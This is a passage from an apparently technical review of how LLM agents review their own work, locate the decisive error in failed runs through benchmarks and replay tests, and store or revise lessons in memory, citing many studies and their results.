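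An agent should also use these sources for its first attempt if it can. Kamoi and colleagues call a comparison unfair if a model can search the web while correcting its answer but not while writing it. Any improvement might then come from the search rather than the review. A trial of self-review should give the same tools to the agents that don't review their work.

A different model can supply information that the agent lacks. In Tao and colleagues' math task, only DeepSeek-R1, the strongest of the five models, was broadly successful at revising other models' answers. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 made different mistakes on about 30 percent of the questions, yet consulting the other model helped only GPT-4o, the weaker of the two, and the benefit disappeared after the first revision. A stronger model also wouldn't supply the missing signup data in the website experiment, because it couldn't observe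 the signups either.

### Training a model to correct itself

Developers can also use reinforcement learning to train a model to revise better. The model attempts a task many times, and training makes rewarded kinds of response more likely. For self-correction, the reward can depend on whether the revised answer is right.

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports an early success, in which a trained model scored 4.4 points higher on its second attempt at a set of math problems than on its first. The model corrected 14.5 percent of its wrong answers, up from 9.5 percent before training. The rate at which it changed right answers to wrong ones fell further, from 15.8 to 1.4 percent.

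The researchers also trained a model on prepared pairs of first and second attempts. It became almost as good at repairing faulty programs from a fixed set, but worse at correcting its own programs. They conclude that a model needs to practice on its own mistakes.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) built the training in *ScRPO* around such mistakes. They saved a model's wrong solutions to math problems that it solved about half the time, then had it analyze each solution and write a corrected one. If the correction was right, the training reinforced only the analysis, so that the model would learn which kinds of analysis led to a correct solution.

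The researchers trained two small models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The method raised their average accuracy on five math benchmarks by 6.0 and 3.2 points, respectively, 2.3 and 1.4 points more than ordinary reinforcement learning did. Asking the untrained models to check their work added 0.4 points for the smaller model and nothing for the larger. Training did not make the models reliable reviewers. At its best, the larger one corrected about 32 percent of the saved errors, up from 15 percent at the start, even with the information that each solution was wrong.

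It is less clear how far these skills carry over to new tasks. The model in the 2024 experiments trained on one set of short programming problems and then gained 12.2 points by revising its answers to another set, about 9 points more than an untrained model. But the two sets were very similar. In *Reflective Recovery*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested transfer between less similar tasks, from math to programming. They cut off failed attempts at math problems, had the model continue them until some reached the right answer, and trained it on those continuations. On programming problems, the resulting models scored 1.5 and 2.2 points higher than models trained on the same number of ordinary correct solutions. The study used supervised training, in which a model imitates examples, so skills learned through reinforcement learning might transfer differently.

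Evidence from agents is more encouraging but less direct. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) describes agents that trained on four kinds of simulated household task and then attempted two new kinds. Agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning succeeded on 58 and 36 percent of the new tasks, by kind. Success rates were about 23 and 14 percentage points higher with meta-reinforcement learning, which trains an agent to adapt to new tasks. But these agents could see the effect of each action, so they had new information to learn from.

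## Finding the decisive error and testing the diagnosis

An external check can show an agent that its run failed, but the agent still has to work out where it went wrong. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors*, tested finding errors separately from fixing them. The models generally struggled to find mistakes in reasoning, even clear-cut ones, but could usually correct a mistake once they were told where it was. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reported that models still had trouble locating errors in math solutions, even with a correct solution for comparison.

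Locating an error in an agent's run is harder still, because a mistake may not cause visible harm until many steps later. The reviewer needs to find the decisive error, the step that would have made the run succeed if corrected. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents and found that faults entered early, often before the step that people had labeled decisive. In most of the runs, the record already contained evidence that would have stopped the failure had an agent used it. A reviewer with the full record therefore has a good chance of finding the error if it doesn't stop at the first symptom.

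### Benchmarks that ask which step was to blame

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark built from the failure logs of 127 multi-agent systems. Each log is labeled with the agent and step responsible for the failure, and a model scores a point for naming the same step. The first methods named the right step 25.5 percent of the time in one half of the benchmark and 8.8 percent in the other. *RAFFLES* (Zhu, Hong and colleagues, 2025) raised these figures to about 52 and 28 percent.

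The labels are open to dispute, partly because researchers define the decisive step differently. *SearchAuditor* (2026) defines it as the point where the agent set out on the wrong path, even if it could have recovered later. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) defines it as the action that made the goal unreachable. Suppose an agent booking a flight ignores a payment error at step 14 and announces at step 20 that the flight is booked. Step 14 is decisive under the first definition, but no step is decisive under the second, because the agent could still have paid when it stopped.

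Models given the same instructions also produce different diagnoses. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) had four leading models label the first mistake in failed programming runs. Models from different families labeled the same step in only 21 of 57 cases. The two newest models also flagged mistakes in 8 of 10 and 10 of 10 successful runs. Some of these may have been real mistakes, but none was decisive, since the runs succeeded.

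### Scoring well without reading the run

Naagarajan and Streif collected failed runs by customer-service agents for a simulated airline and a simulated shop. On three of their five sets of runs, always naming the last step as the decisive error was more accurate than having GPT-4o read the runs and find it. This simple rule was right 67, 88 and 96 percent of the time on those three sets.

The rule worked because of how the researchers had labeled the failures. Most of these agents failed by giving up early, without doing anything that made the goal unreachable. These runs had no decisive step, so the researchers labeled the point where the agent gave up, which is usually at or near the end. In a larger set of 596 failures, replay confirmed a decisive step in only 66, or 11 percent. On failures with a confirmed step, the rule was little better than guessing.

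GPT-4o tended to name a cause earlier than the point where the agent gave up, so its low scores don't show that it misunderstood the runs. When Naagarajan and Streif told a Mistral model to treat the giving-up point as decisive, its accuracy rose from 41 to 85 percent on one set and from 5 to 31 percent on another.

The last-step rule is much less useful elsewhere. On the two halves of Who&When, the best rule based only on a step's position scores 12 and 16 percent. The best published method scores about three times as high as that rule on one half, but the benchmark's original methods scored lower than the rule on the other. Naagarajan and Streif recommend reporting how much a method outscores the best position-based rule, which would make scores from different benchmarks easier to interpret.

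A newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, has a different shortcut. Its more than 12,000 failures were created by inserting an error at a known step, so nobody had to judge where the error was. But *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) found that in one of the benchmark's agent systems, the written reasoning stopped right after the inserted error in 310 of 311 runs. Picking the last step with any reasoning was therefore right 99.7 percent of the time, while GPT-4.1 scored 58.8 percent.

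Models trained on these labels learned the shortcut. They scored almost 100 percent, then lost between 31 and 99 points when Xu and Gao added ordinary reasoning after the error. Models without this training lost at most 9 points. A developer who trains on such a benchmark could get a reviewer that scores very well on it but can't find errors in real runs.

Inserted errors can also be easier to recognize than natural ones. On another benchmark, a simple program that read the words of one turn at a time located 66 percent of inserted errors but 20 percent of natural ones. GPT-4.1 located 48 percent of inserted errors and 55 percent of natural ones. The two kinds of error came partly from different kinds of task, which may explain some of the difference.

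### Testing a diagnosis by replay

Replay avoids the argument over labels by testing whether a proposed correction works. Canale and Soulis (2026) built a benchmark on this idea in *ReplayRCA*. Its agents work in the simulated back office of an online shop, where they can read policies, issue refunds and email customers. In a typical task, a customer asks for compensation for late deliveries, and the agent has to find the current policy, deduct earlier refunds and ignore a false claim in the customer's message. A program compares the final state of the shop with the correct one, so no model has to judge whether the agent succeeded.

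The test of a diagnosis works as follows:

1. A model, called the diagnoser, reads the complete record of a failed run. It knows that the run failed but not why.
2. The diagnoser names one step and one action to replace the agent's action at that step.
3. The software restores the state just before that step by repeating all the earlier actions, and checks that every tool reply matches the record exactly.
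4. The software carries out the replacement action and shows the result to the original agent, which continues on its own. It does this five times.
5. The software goes back to the same point and repeats the agent's original action, again with five continuations. This is the placebo.
6. The score is the success rate after the replacement minus the success rate after the placebo.

Canale and Soulis call this score causal repair. If the agent succeeds in 4 of 5 continuations after the replacement and 1 of 5 after the placebo, the score is:

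100 × (4/5 − 1/5) = +60 points

The placebo removes successes the agent would have had anyway. When the researchers replayed agents' own actions from randomly chosen steps, the agents succeeded 27.7 percent of the time.

Restricting the diagnoser to one action also keeps it from coaching the agent. The software deletes free-text explanations from the replacement action and shortens other text, so the diagnoser can't include a plan for the rest of the task.

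The +60 in the example comes from a real run in which the agent sent a customer an incomplete email about compensation. The table shows some of the corrections models proposed.

| Diagnoser | Proposed correction | Successes after correction | Successes after placebo | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | Send a different email at step 43 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Send a different email at step 43 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +60 |
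| Claude Fable 5.1 | Look up an order at step 34 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Look up another order at step 34 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +20 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Change a refund at step 42 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Fable 5.1 chose steps nine apart as the decisive error and got the same score. A benchmark with a single correct label would have marked at least one of them wrong. The agent often recovered when it repeated its original refund but never after Gemini's correction, so the correction made things worse.

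Five continuations of each kind are too few to settle what happened in a single run. If the agent had a 50 percent chance of success either way, the two success rates would still differ by at least 60 points about 11 percent of the time. With ten of each kind, that falls to about 1 percent. An agent that replays its own failures should use more than five of each when a diagnosis matters.

### How well models repaired failures

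Canale and Soulis collected 62 failures by small models. To make bad luck an unlikely explanation, they kept only failures on tasks where the agent failed at least two of three new attempts and rarely recovered when restarted. The runs averaged 66 steps.

Thirteen models diagnosed these failures. Grok 4.7 scored highest, at +51.3 points (confidence interval 40 to 63), and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored lowest, at +32.3. None of the 78 pairwise differences between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the results don't support a ranking. Claude Haiku 5.5 gained 15.2 points when it could reason for longer. On five of the failures, no model succeeded.

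The last-step shortcut did badly here. GPT-6.1 Sol scored +45.2 when it could choose any step, but 17.1 points less when it had to act at the last one. The last step was still sometimes the right choice. When models chose it themselves, the agent succeeded 90 percent of the time, mostly in runs where the only problem was a missing final action.

A reviewer could also ask several models where the error is and go with the majority. Their agreement is useful evidence, since corrections at the step most other models chose scored 48.1 points on average, compared with 30.5 at other steps. But agreeing on the step doesn't guarantee a good correction. GPT-6 Astra agreed with the majority most often, on 87 percent of the failures, yet ranked only eighth for repair.

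These results don't measure how well agents diagnose their own runs. Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna served as diagnosers and also produced 21 of the 62 failures, but Canale and Soulis don't report separate scores for each model on its own runs. The diagnosers also read each run as a record. An agent that reviews its work at the end of the original conversation might do worse, given how leniently models rated their own patches in that position.

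*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) describes a system closer to self-review. When a review finds that an attempt has failed, the system returns to an earlier checkpoint and gives the next attempt a summary of what the agent tried, why it failed and which assumptions turned out to be false. Comparing these attempts with ones that resume from the same checkpoint without the summary would show whether the agent's own diagnosis helped.

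### Explaining a failure and preventing one

Canale and Soulis also tested whether models could prevent failures as they happened. Five models supervised 87 recorded runs, 62 of which were heading for failure and 25 for success. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, the supervisor could let the agent proceed or replace the action with another. It could intervene only once per run, with a five-point penalty for doing so.

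GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best models at diagnosing failures but the weakest at supervising live runs. On the 62 failing runs, its live interventions raised the success rate by 30.6 percentage points, 14.5 less than its corrections did when it saw the whole run. The three other models tested in both roles showed no significant difference between the roles, so the gap may be specific to this model.

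GPT-6.1 Sol intervened in all 62 runs, so it didn't miss the failures, but the problem seems to have been when and how it intervened. In 40 percent of the runs, it intervened earlier than the point it named in its own diagnosis. In 81 percent, it made the agent read something, such as a policy or an order, compared with 41 to 48 percent for the other supervisors, but an agent that has just read the right policy can still misapply it ten steps later.

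The diagnosers also had an advantage over the supervisors because they knew the run had failed. That knowledge can lead to hindsight bias, and an agent that explains a failure accurately may still miss the same mistake on its next run.

A small model can be effective at preventing failures. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small open-weight model, gained 27.5 points after accounting for the downsides of interventions, close to the top score of 29.1. But it wrote more than eight times as much text per check as GPT-6.1 Sol, so using it may not save as much as its size suggests.

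### Other methods that use replay

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) looks for the step responsible for a failure by trying replacements throughout the run. A model proposes three corrections for each step, and the step counts as responsible if at least one correction leads to success. The method repaired 555 of 1,299 failures, or 42.7 percent.

That figure is hard to compare with ReplayRCA's scores because CausalFlow has no placebo, and counting the best of three tries makes lucky successes more likely. If an agent has a 20 percent chance of succeeding after a useless correction, it has about a 49 percent chance (1 − 0.8³) of succeeding at least once in three tries.

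Two other features may have raised the result. In the web-search tasks, a model predicted whether each correction would succeed, and the agent never continued from it. The researchers checked a sample of the predicted successes by hand and confirmed about 91 percent on one benchmark and 86 percent on another. The model proposing corrections could also see the right answer, with instructions not to use it directly. Hiding the answer lowered the result by 21 points on a benchmark where the method had repaired only 21.9 percent of failures. An agent reviewing its own work usually won't have the answer, so designers can't expect similar results on such tasks.

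Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *REFLECT*, use replay to improve the diagnosis. Their method proposes which step contains the error, tests a correction through replay and uses the result to revise its choice. On all four benchmarks they tried, it located errors more accurately than other methods using the same reviewing model. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, note that REFLECT also includes placebos and deliberate corrections at the wrong step, but doesn't report how faithfully its replays reproduce the original run.

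AgentDebug restarts the agent from the critical step with feedback about the error. This is closer to how an agent would use a written review, but a success is harder to interpret because any sensible hint might have helped the agent, even if the method had identified the wrong step.

*Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tried six ways of repairing 536 failures by multi-agent systems and found some evidence that location matters.

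| Method | Attempts allowed | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Start again with no advice | 3 | 6.9% |
| Reflect on the failed answer, then start again | 3 | 4.3% |
| Get criticism from another agent, then start again | 3 | 3.7% |
| Replay from the last step | 1 | 1.3% |
| Replay from a random step | 1 | 3.7% |
| Replay from a suspicious step, with advice about the problem there | 1 | 20.1% |

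Reflecting was no better than simply trying again. But the agents reflected only on their final answer, which may not have shown them what had gone wrong. The most successful method used a monitor to check each step for signs of trouble, such as a tool error the agent hadn't dealt with. This method supplied both the location of the problem and advice, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

Luan and colleagues also show why a successful rerun doesn't prove that a repair worked. When they repeated 54 successful runs three times each, 39 failed at least once. In one case, agents had to find how often it had snowed on New Year's Eve in Chicago over ten years, but couldn't get the weather data. One rerun passed with the accepted answer of 30 percent, even though the agent still had no data and wrote that it had relied on general historical patterns.

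### What replay can get wrong

**The restored state may differ from the original.** An agent can't unsend an email, and repeating a real payment would charge the customer twice, so replays need a copy of the environment. Errors in the copy can be hard to notice. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. The restored copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when the tool failure rate was 5 percent, and in 20 when it was 20 percent. The saved states left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided when a tool failed. Once the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the original.

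The mismatches never changed the final result in this test, which used a fixed program in place of a language model. They still show that a developer needs to compare a restored run with the original, because comparing copies with each other would have missed the problem. The correction and the placebo can be compared fairly if they start from the same faulty copy, but the result may not apply to the run that failed.

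*Before the Fall* found that 7 of 25 natural failures did not replay consistently, and recommends that researchers report this uncertainty. For those runs, the correct diagnosis may be that we don't know which step caused the failure.

**Testing one correction at a time can miss errors when a run has several.** Suppose an agent books a flight for the wrong date and also fails to pay. Either correction alone would score zero, because the flight would still be unpaid or on the wrong date. The ReplayRCA results fit this pattern. The average score was +73.5 on failures where the only problems were a missing refund and a missing or incomplete email, but +13.4 on failures with three or more kinds of problem. An agent could test pairs of corrections, but a run with 66 steps has 2,145 pairs of steps, so it would need to pick a few likely ones.

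**A repair can succeed without fixing the root cause.** Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40. Making it read the policy may repair the run, but so may entering the right amount at step 40. Both corrections could earn the same score, but only the first would help with the next customer. *TrajAudit* (2026), which also tests diagnoses by resuming corrected runs, concludes that a successful repair doesn't prove the corrected step was the only cause.

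Self-review should produce a lesson the agent can use again, but a correction that supplies the answer can pass the replay test without teaching the agent anything. The agent should therefore test the most general correction it expects to work. "Read the current refund policy before issuing a refund" is a better candidate than "refund €26.55", even if the exact amount is more likely to fix this run.

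### When the agent can't replay the run

An agent that can't restore the environment can still test its diagnosis on new tasks. *ProbeAgent* (2026) turns explanations of failures into new tests and checks whether the same error recurs. If an agent thinks it failed because it treats "held" as "paid", a developer can give it several simulated bookings in which the payment tool returns "held". If the agent handles them all correctly, the explanation is probably wrong or incomplete. If it keeps making the mistake, the explanation is more credible, although something else may have caused the original failure. New tasks also show whether the problem extends beyond one run, which a replay can't show.

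The agent can also compare the failed run with similar runs that succeeded. *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference* (2026) describes FAMAS, a method that ranks agents by how their appearances differ between failed and successful runs. A single agent could rank its own actions the same way. This may narrow down the possible causes, but it can't separate a cause from something that merely tends to accompany failure. For instance, an agent may search for help more often in runs that are already going badly, which would make searching look harmful.

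If the agent can't reliably identify a single step as the decisive error, it can name a range. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) describes a statistical method that chooses a run of consecutive steps long enough to contain the decisive error with a set level of confidence. The paper uses the range to decide how far back to restart an agent, but a range is also useful in a written review, where "The error is somewhere in steps 12 to 16" shows the next reader where to look without claiming more than the evidence supports.

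The agent should check its diagnosis against the record and, where it safely can, against the outside world. For the flight, it could quote the payment tool's reply at step 14 and look up the reservation without changing anything. These checks would establish that the flight is unpaid and that the agent had the information at the time. They wouldn't prove that reading the reply more carefully would have led to a booking, because the agent's card might have been declined anyway. The review should record that claim as untested.

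## Turning a lesson into changed behaviour

A team can diagnose a mistake correctly and still repeat it. CBS News' *Learning in the Thick of It*, which summarizes a 2005 *Harvard Business Review* article by Darling, Parry and Moore, describes a manufacturing executive reading the after-action review of a failed project. The project had run into trouble twice before, but the team hadn't used the lessons the company already had, and the report presented the same mistakes as new discoveries.

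The article argues that people haven't learned a lesson until they change what they do. It recommends dividing a large project into phases with a short review after each, so that the team has to apply its lessons in the next phase. It also recommends a "before-action review", in which the team asks what it wants to achieve, what difficulties it expects, what anyone has learned from similar projects and what will make this one succeed. This is management advice rather than experimental evidence, but the soldiers in Haiti did something similar, trying each lesson in the next town.

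An agent, like a company, can record lessons and never use them. A saved lesson changes behaviour only if the harness loads it for the right task and the agent follows it.

### How an agent keeps a lesson

A memory for lessons works in five steps:

1. **Write.** A model reads the run record and writes a lesson, such as "If the booking tool returns 'held', pay before reporting the flight as booked."
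2. **Select.** The system decides whether the lesson is worth keeping.
3. **Retrieve.** When a new task arrives, the system looks for lessons from similar tasks.
4. **Apply.** The harness adds those lessons to the context, and the agent acts on them or ignores them.
5. **Revise.** The system merges, corrects or deletes lessons as more runs come in.

Reflexion had little need to select or retrieve lessons, because the agent read its reflection on a failed attempt just before trying the same task again. Later systems apply lessons to different tasks, which makes it much harder to select and retrieve the right ones.

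*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system. After each task, a model judges whether the agent succeeded, without seeing the correct answer, and extracts strategies from successes and warnings from failures. The system simply adds these to its memory. On a set of shopping tasks, the judge was right only 73 percent of the time, but in simulations the agent did about equally well with judges that were 70 to 90 percent accurate.

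*Agentic Context Engineering* (ACE; Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) divides the work among three roles: one does the task, another draws lessons from it and a third turns them into short entries in a playbook. Each entry has a count of how often the agent has marked it helpful or harmful. Ordinary software, not a model, merges new entries into the playbook, because a model that rewrites its whole memory can delete most of it. In one example, an agent scored 66.7 percent with a memory of 18,282 tokens. At the next rewrite, the model cut the memory to 122 tokens and the agent's score fell to 57.1 percent, below the 63.7 percent it scored with no memory.

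Two systems from late 2026 are more selective about what they keep. *Hippo* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) has the agent attempt each task several times and compare the attempts, because a single failure may come from a bad plan or from a good plan carried out badly. It draws lessons only if at least one attempt fails or succeeds for the wrong reasons. It then compares each new lesson with similar ones in memory, merges duplicates and resolves conflicts by stating when each lesson applies.

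*From Reflection to Co-Evolution* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes Anchor, a system that checks whether a lesson changes the model's choices before storing it. Anchor goes back to the decision the lesson came from and measures how likely the model is to choose each action with and without the lesson. To be stored, a lesson from a good decision has to make that action more likely, and a lesson from a bad decision has to make the action less likely or make the model prefer another.

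Each of these papers reports a clear gain over an agent with no memory:

| System | Tasks and model | No memory | Best other memory method tested | This system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoningBank | Websites, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5% | 44.1% | 48.8% |
| ACE, learning as it works | Simulated apps, DeepSeek-V3.1 | 42.4% | 51.9% | 59.5% |
| Hippo | Websites, GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.2% | 64.4% | 72.9% |
| Anchor | Simulated household, Qwen3.5-27B | 61.2% | 92.5% | 96.3% |

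These gains may not carry over to other models and tasks. ReasoningBank added 8.3 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash in its original paper, but only 0.2 points when Song and colleagues tested it with GPT-5.6 Sol. Yin and colleagues, however, found a 19-point gain on household tasks. A developer should therefore measure the benefit on the agent's own work.

Many lessons also have no effect. Yin and colleagues tested 2,785 candidate lessons and found that most barely changed the type of action the model preferred. Song and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Zhao and colleagues replaced agents' condensed lessons with meaningless symbols. Success rates did not consistently fall, even for agents using ReasoningBank. A trial of stored lessons therefore needs a placebo, such as an irrelevant note of the same length.

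A lesson can also improve an agent's habits without covering what the task requires. *SEAGym* (2026) found this with ACE's lessons. In one programming task, the agent tested its program but overlooked a requirement about which files should be left at the end.

### Lessons from successes and from failures

Agents seem to benefit from lessons from both successes and failures, but failures apparently help only if the system turns them into usable warnings. With ReasoningBank, Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 46.5 percent of 187 shopping tasks using lessons from successes alone and 49.7 percent when it also had lessons from failures, a difference of only about six tasks. An older method that stores successful routines fell from 44.4 to 42.2 percent when the researchers added failures to its memory.

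Yin and colleagues found a larger difference. On 402 household tasks, their agent succeeded 61.2 percent of the time without memory, 83.8 percent with lessons from bad decisions, 86.8 percent with lessons from good ones and 96.3 percent with both. The two kinds of lesson partly overlap, since their separate gains add up to more than the combined gain, but each still adds to what the other provides.

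The study of Israeli soldiers could not make this comparison. Anchor also classifies individual decisions rather than whole runs, so it can learn from a good step in a failed run. *CHIME* (2026) likewise warns that an agent's final result is a biased measure of its plan's quality.

### How a wrong lesson spreads

Agents tend to copy what they retrieve. Xiong, Lin and colleagues studied three agents that stored past runs as examples in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025). The more a new task resembled a stored one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output, including any errors. If the agent then stored a run with a copied error, that run could mislead it on the next similar task.

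The researchers compared four rules for adding runs to memory, mostly using GPT-4o mini, a small, old model. The table shows the share of tasks each agent got right.

| Runs added to memory | Querying health records | Planning a car's path | Identifying network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (fixed starting examples) | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| All | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Those a model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
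| Those that passed a comparison with the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Agents that stored every run performed worse than agents that added nothing new to memory. To test whether errors in the stored runs were the cause, the researchers replaced the driving agent's stored outputs with correct ones. The agent did better, and its advantage over the version with uncorrected memory grew over time when that version stored every run or only the runs a model approved.

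Written lessons can do similar damage. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) describes an agent that combined ingredients to make gems in a game. After one combination failed, the agent wrote a rule against many others, including one that would have worked. Because the agent then avoided the working combination, it was unlikely to discover its mistake.

A wrong lesson can even seem to gain support. The agent in the example saved the lesson "Use B" after a single failure by A, the more reliable payment service. Over the next 100 bookings, about 60 payments go through, and each seems to confirm the lesson, but the agent collects no new evidence about A. If it reviews these runs, it may well write the same lesson again in different words.

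Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, use the term "error reproduction" for when a lesson containing an error shapes a run, and a model then draws a new lesson with the same error from that run. Deleting the original lesson leaves both the run and the new lesson in place. They found associations between earlier and later lessons that fit this account, but note that these don't establish cause and effect.

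### Removing wrong lessons

An obvious remedy is to delete entries that lead to poor results. Xiong and colleagues tried deleting a stored run once the agent had used it several times and the average result of those uses fell below a threshold. When they judged results against the correct answers, deletion improved all three agents by 0.9 to 4.3 points. When a model judged the results, the health-records agent gained slightly, but the driving agent lost 3 points and the network agent lost 7.6. The model's mistakes had affected both what the agents stored and what they deleted.

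Deleting entries that the agents rarely used was safer. It shrank the memories by 60 to 85 percent and never lowered performance by more than 1.5 points. But this rule would keep a wrong lesson that comes up often.

Good feedback matters for written lessons too. ACE did well on simulated apps without being given the correct answers, because the agent could see whether its code ran. It had no such signal when labeling terms in financial documents. On that task, learning as it worked raised accuracy from 70.7 to 76.7 percent when it was given the correct answers, but lowered it to 67.3 percent when it wasn't.

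A threshold can also miss lessons that make the agent do worse than it would without them. The agent succeeds in 60 percent of runs with "Use B", so a rule that deletes lessons with a success rate below 50 percent would keep it. Withholding the lesson from a random share of runs shows how often the agent succeeds without it. If the agent succeeds in 48 of 80 runs with "Use B" and in 18 of 20 without it, the lesson is probably doing harm. Withholding a good lesson makes those runs less likely to succeed, but that loss may be small compared with the harm of following a bad lesson indefinitely.

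Anchor's test would not catch this lesson either. The model decides which past decisions were good or bad, and the test checks whether the lesson makes the good ones more likely and the bad ones less likely. If the model wrongly blames its choice of A, "Use B" passes because it makes A less likely. Unlike the replays that test a diagnosis, Anchor doesn't continue the run to see whether the new choice works. It also needs the model's token probabilities, which some commercial models don't provide.

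The filter still made a large difference to the household agent. Keeping every lesson gave a success rate of 73.4 percent, and keeping only those with a large effect gave 74.9 percent. Also requiring the effect to be in the intended direction raised the rate to 96.3 percent. Many of the rejected lessons must have had the opposite of their intended effect, such as making an action more likely when they were meant to discourage it.

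Another safeguard is to count how many runs support each lesson. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes a system that merges near-duplicate lessons and records how many it combined. It extracted 290 lessons from 147 runs and merged them into 191 guidelines, 144 of which rested on a single lesson. Most of the rules an agent learns from experience may therefore each come from only one event. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) compares memory designs, including one that keeps a rule inactive until several episodes support it.

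Such counts mean little if the agent already had the lesson in its context during the supporting runs. The harness should therefore record which lessons the agent had in context during each run. It can then leave runs that included the lesson out of that lesson's count. If a lesson turns out to be wrong, the harness can also find any later lessons that came from runs it influenced.

### Storing runs instead of lessons

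Wang and colleagues propose the more radical solution of not storing lessons. Their agent keeps its past runs and results. For each new task, it retrieves similar runs and either reads them directly or writes guidance from them that it discards afterwards. The system chooses between these options based on what has worked for similar tasks.

They tested this on household, shopping and science tasks with three models. Averaged over the nine combinations, the success rates were:

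| What the agent keeps | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.6% |
| Written lessons | 49.0% |
| Runs and written lessons | 49.3% |
| Runs | 53.5% |
| Runs, with temporary guidance | 59.9% |

On average, agents performed better with stored lessons than with no memory, but worse than with the runs the lessons came from. In four further comparisons that differed only in whether the guidance was stored or discarded, discarding it was better every time. The advantage was 28 points for Llama 4 Scout on household tasks, but only 3 points for Qwen3-Coder-Next, which already succeeded more than 90 percent of the time. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that errors can still spread through the stored runs.

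Results from other studies differ on whether agents should keep raw runs or the lessons drawn from them. *Learn2Play Bench* found that with the model Kimi K3, raw runs worked better than methods that drew rules from them, because the agent could reinterpret the original evidence. *EvoHarnessBench* (2026) found the opposite when the agent's tools changed over time. Agents passed 38.6 percent of tasks with structured memories, 33.0 percent with raw runs and 30.2 percent with no memory. Raw runs may be a poor guide after a tool changes because they are full of details that no longer apply.

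An agent can link each lesson to the run and step it came from. It then has a short instruction for everyday use and can go back to the original evidence if the instruction stops working. Storage is cheap, so there is little reason to delete a run just because a model has summarized it.

### Training on accounts of past attempts

A developer can also train lessons into the model's weights. In *Shockingly Simple Self-Retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL*, Light, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained a model only on its own accounts of what it had done, to test whether learning to explain past attempts would improve later ones.

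The model, Qwen3.5-4B, first tried to fix a bug in real software. It then read a shortened record of the attempt, along with its patch and the test results, and wrote four accounts of what had happened. Each account was supposed to include an important decision or assumption, the evidence for or against it, any correction needed and the situations in which the lesson would apply. The researchers trained the model to produce these accounts but did not directly train it on the actions it had taken. They then repeated the process with new attempts. The model never saw its old accounts while working, so any improvement had to come from the change in its weights.

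Twenty rounds of training on accounts raised the model's success rate from 44.2 to 49.2 percent on 500 bugs that weren't used in training. Ordinary reinforcement learning reached 48.0 percent after 40 rounds. The methods differ by only six bugs, but training on accounts reached 49.0 percent in 1.3 hours, while reinforcement learning took 8.3 hours to reach 48.0 percent. On a harder set of bugs, the untrained model scored 23.9 percent and reinforcement learning 25.3 percent. The paper gives two figures for training on accounts, 26.8 and 29.0 percent.

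With this method, a model can also learn when every attempt fails and ordinary reinforcement learning has no successes to reward. The researchers chose individual tasks that the model had failed 64 times out of 64 and trained a separate copy on each. On two of them, the success rate reached 1.8 and 3.3 percent. These rates are low, but they show that a model can make some progress by explaining failures alone.

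None of this shows that the accounts were true. Light and colleagues did not filter them for accuracy, and they warn that the method could reinforce mistaken explanations. The model also reached the same 49.2 percent when it wrote its accounts without seeing the final test results, so it evidently didn't need to know whether it had succeeded. It could still see the output of any tests it had run itself.

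The content of the accounts seems to matter. When the researchers asked the model to explain how it could have solved a problem more directly, its later attempts were about 12 percent shorter. In another test, they gave extra weight to the parts of the accounts that stated corrections or evidence. After one round, the model solved about 54 percent of a set of training problems, compared with 51 percent when all parts had equal weight. But a false explanation can change behavior as easily as a true one. A better test would be to train one copy of the model on diagnoses that passed a replay and another on diagnoses that failed, then compare their later performance.

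Until someone runs that test, notes are the safer place for an unverified lesson, because a developer can still delete them.

### Learning from users' corrections

Companies can also learn from the sessions of agents already in use, whose users often provide the external check. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Tencent, the Chinese technology company, that trains a tool to suggest code as developers type. The system compares each suggestion with the code the developer eventually leaves in place. Another model trims that code to a suitable length, and the system trains the tool to suggest the trimmed version in the first place.

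Developers accepted 25.7 percent of suggestions before this training and 35.7 percent after it. The improvement extended to users outside the company, and performance kept rising as the researchers added data. However, acceptance shows that a developer found a suggestion useful at the time, which is weaker evidence than testing whether the code works.

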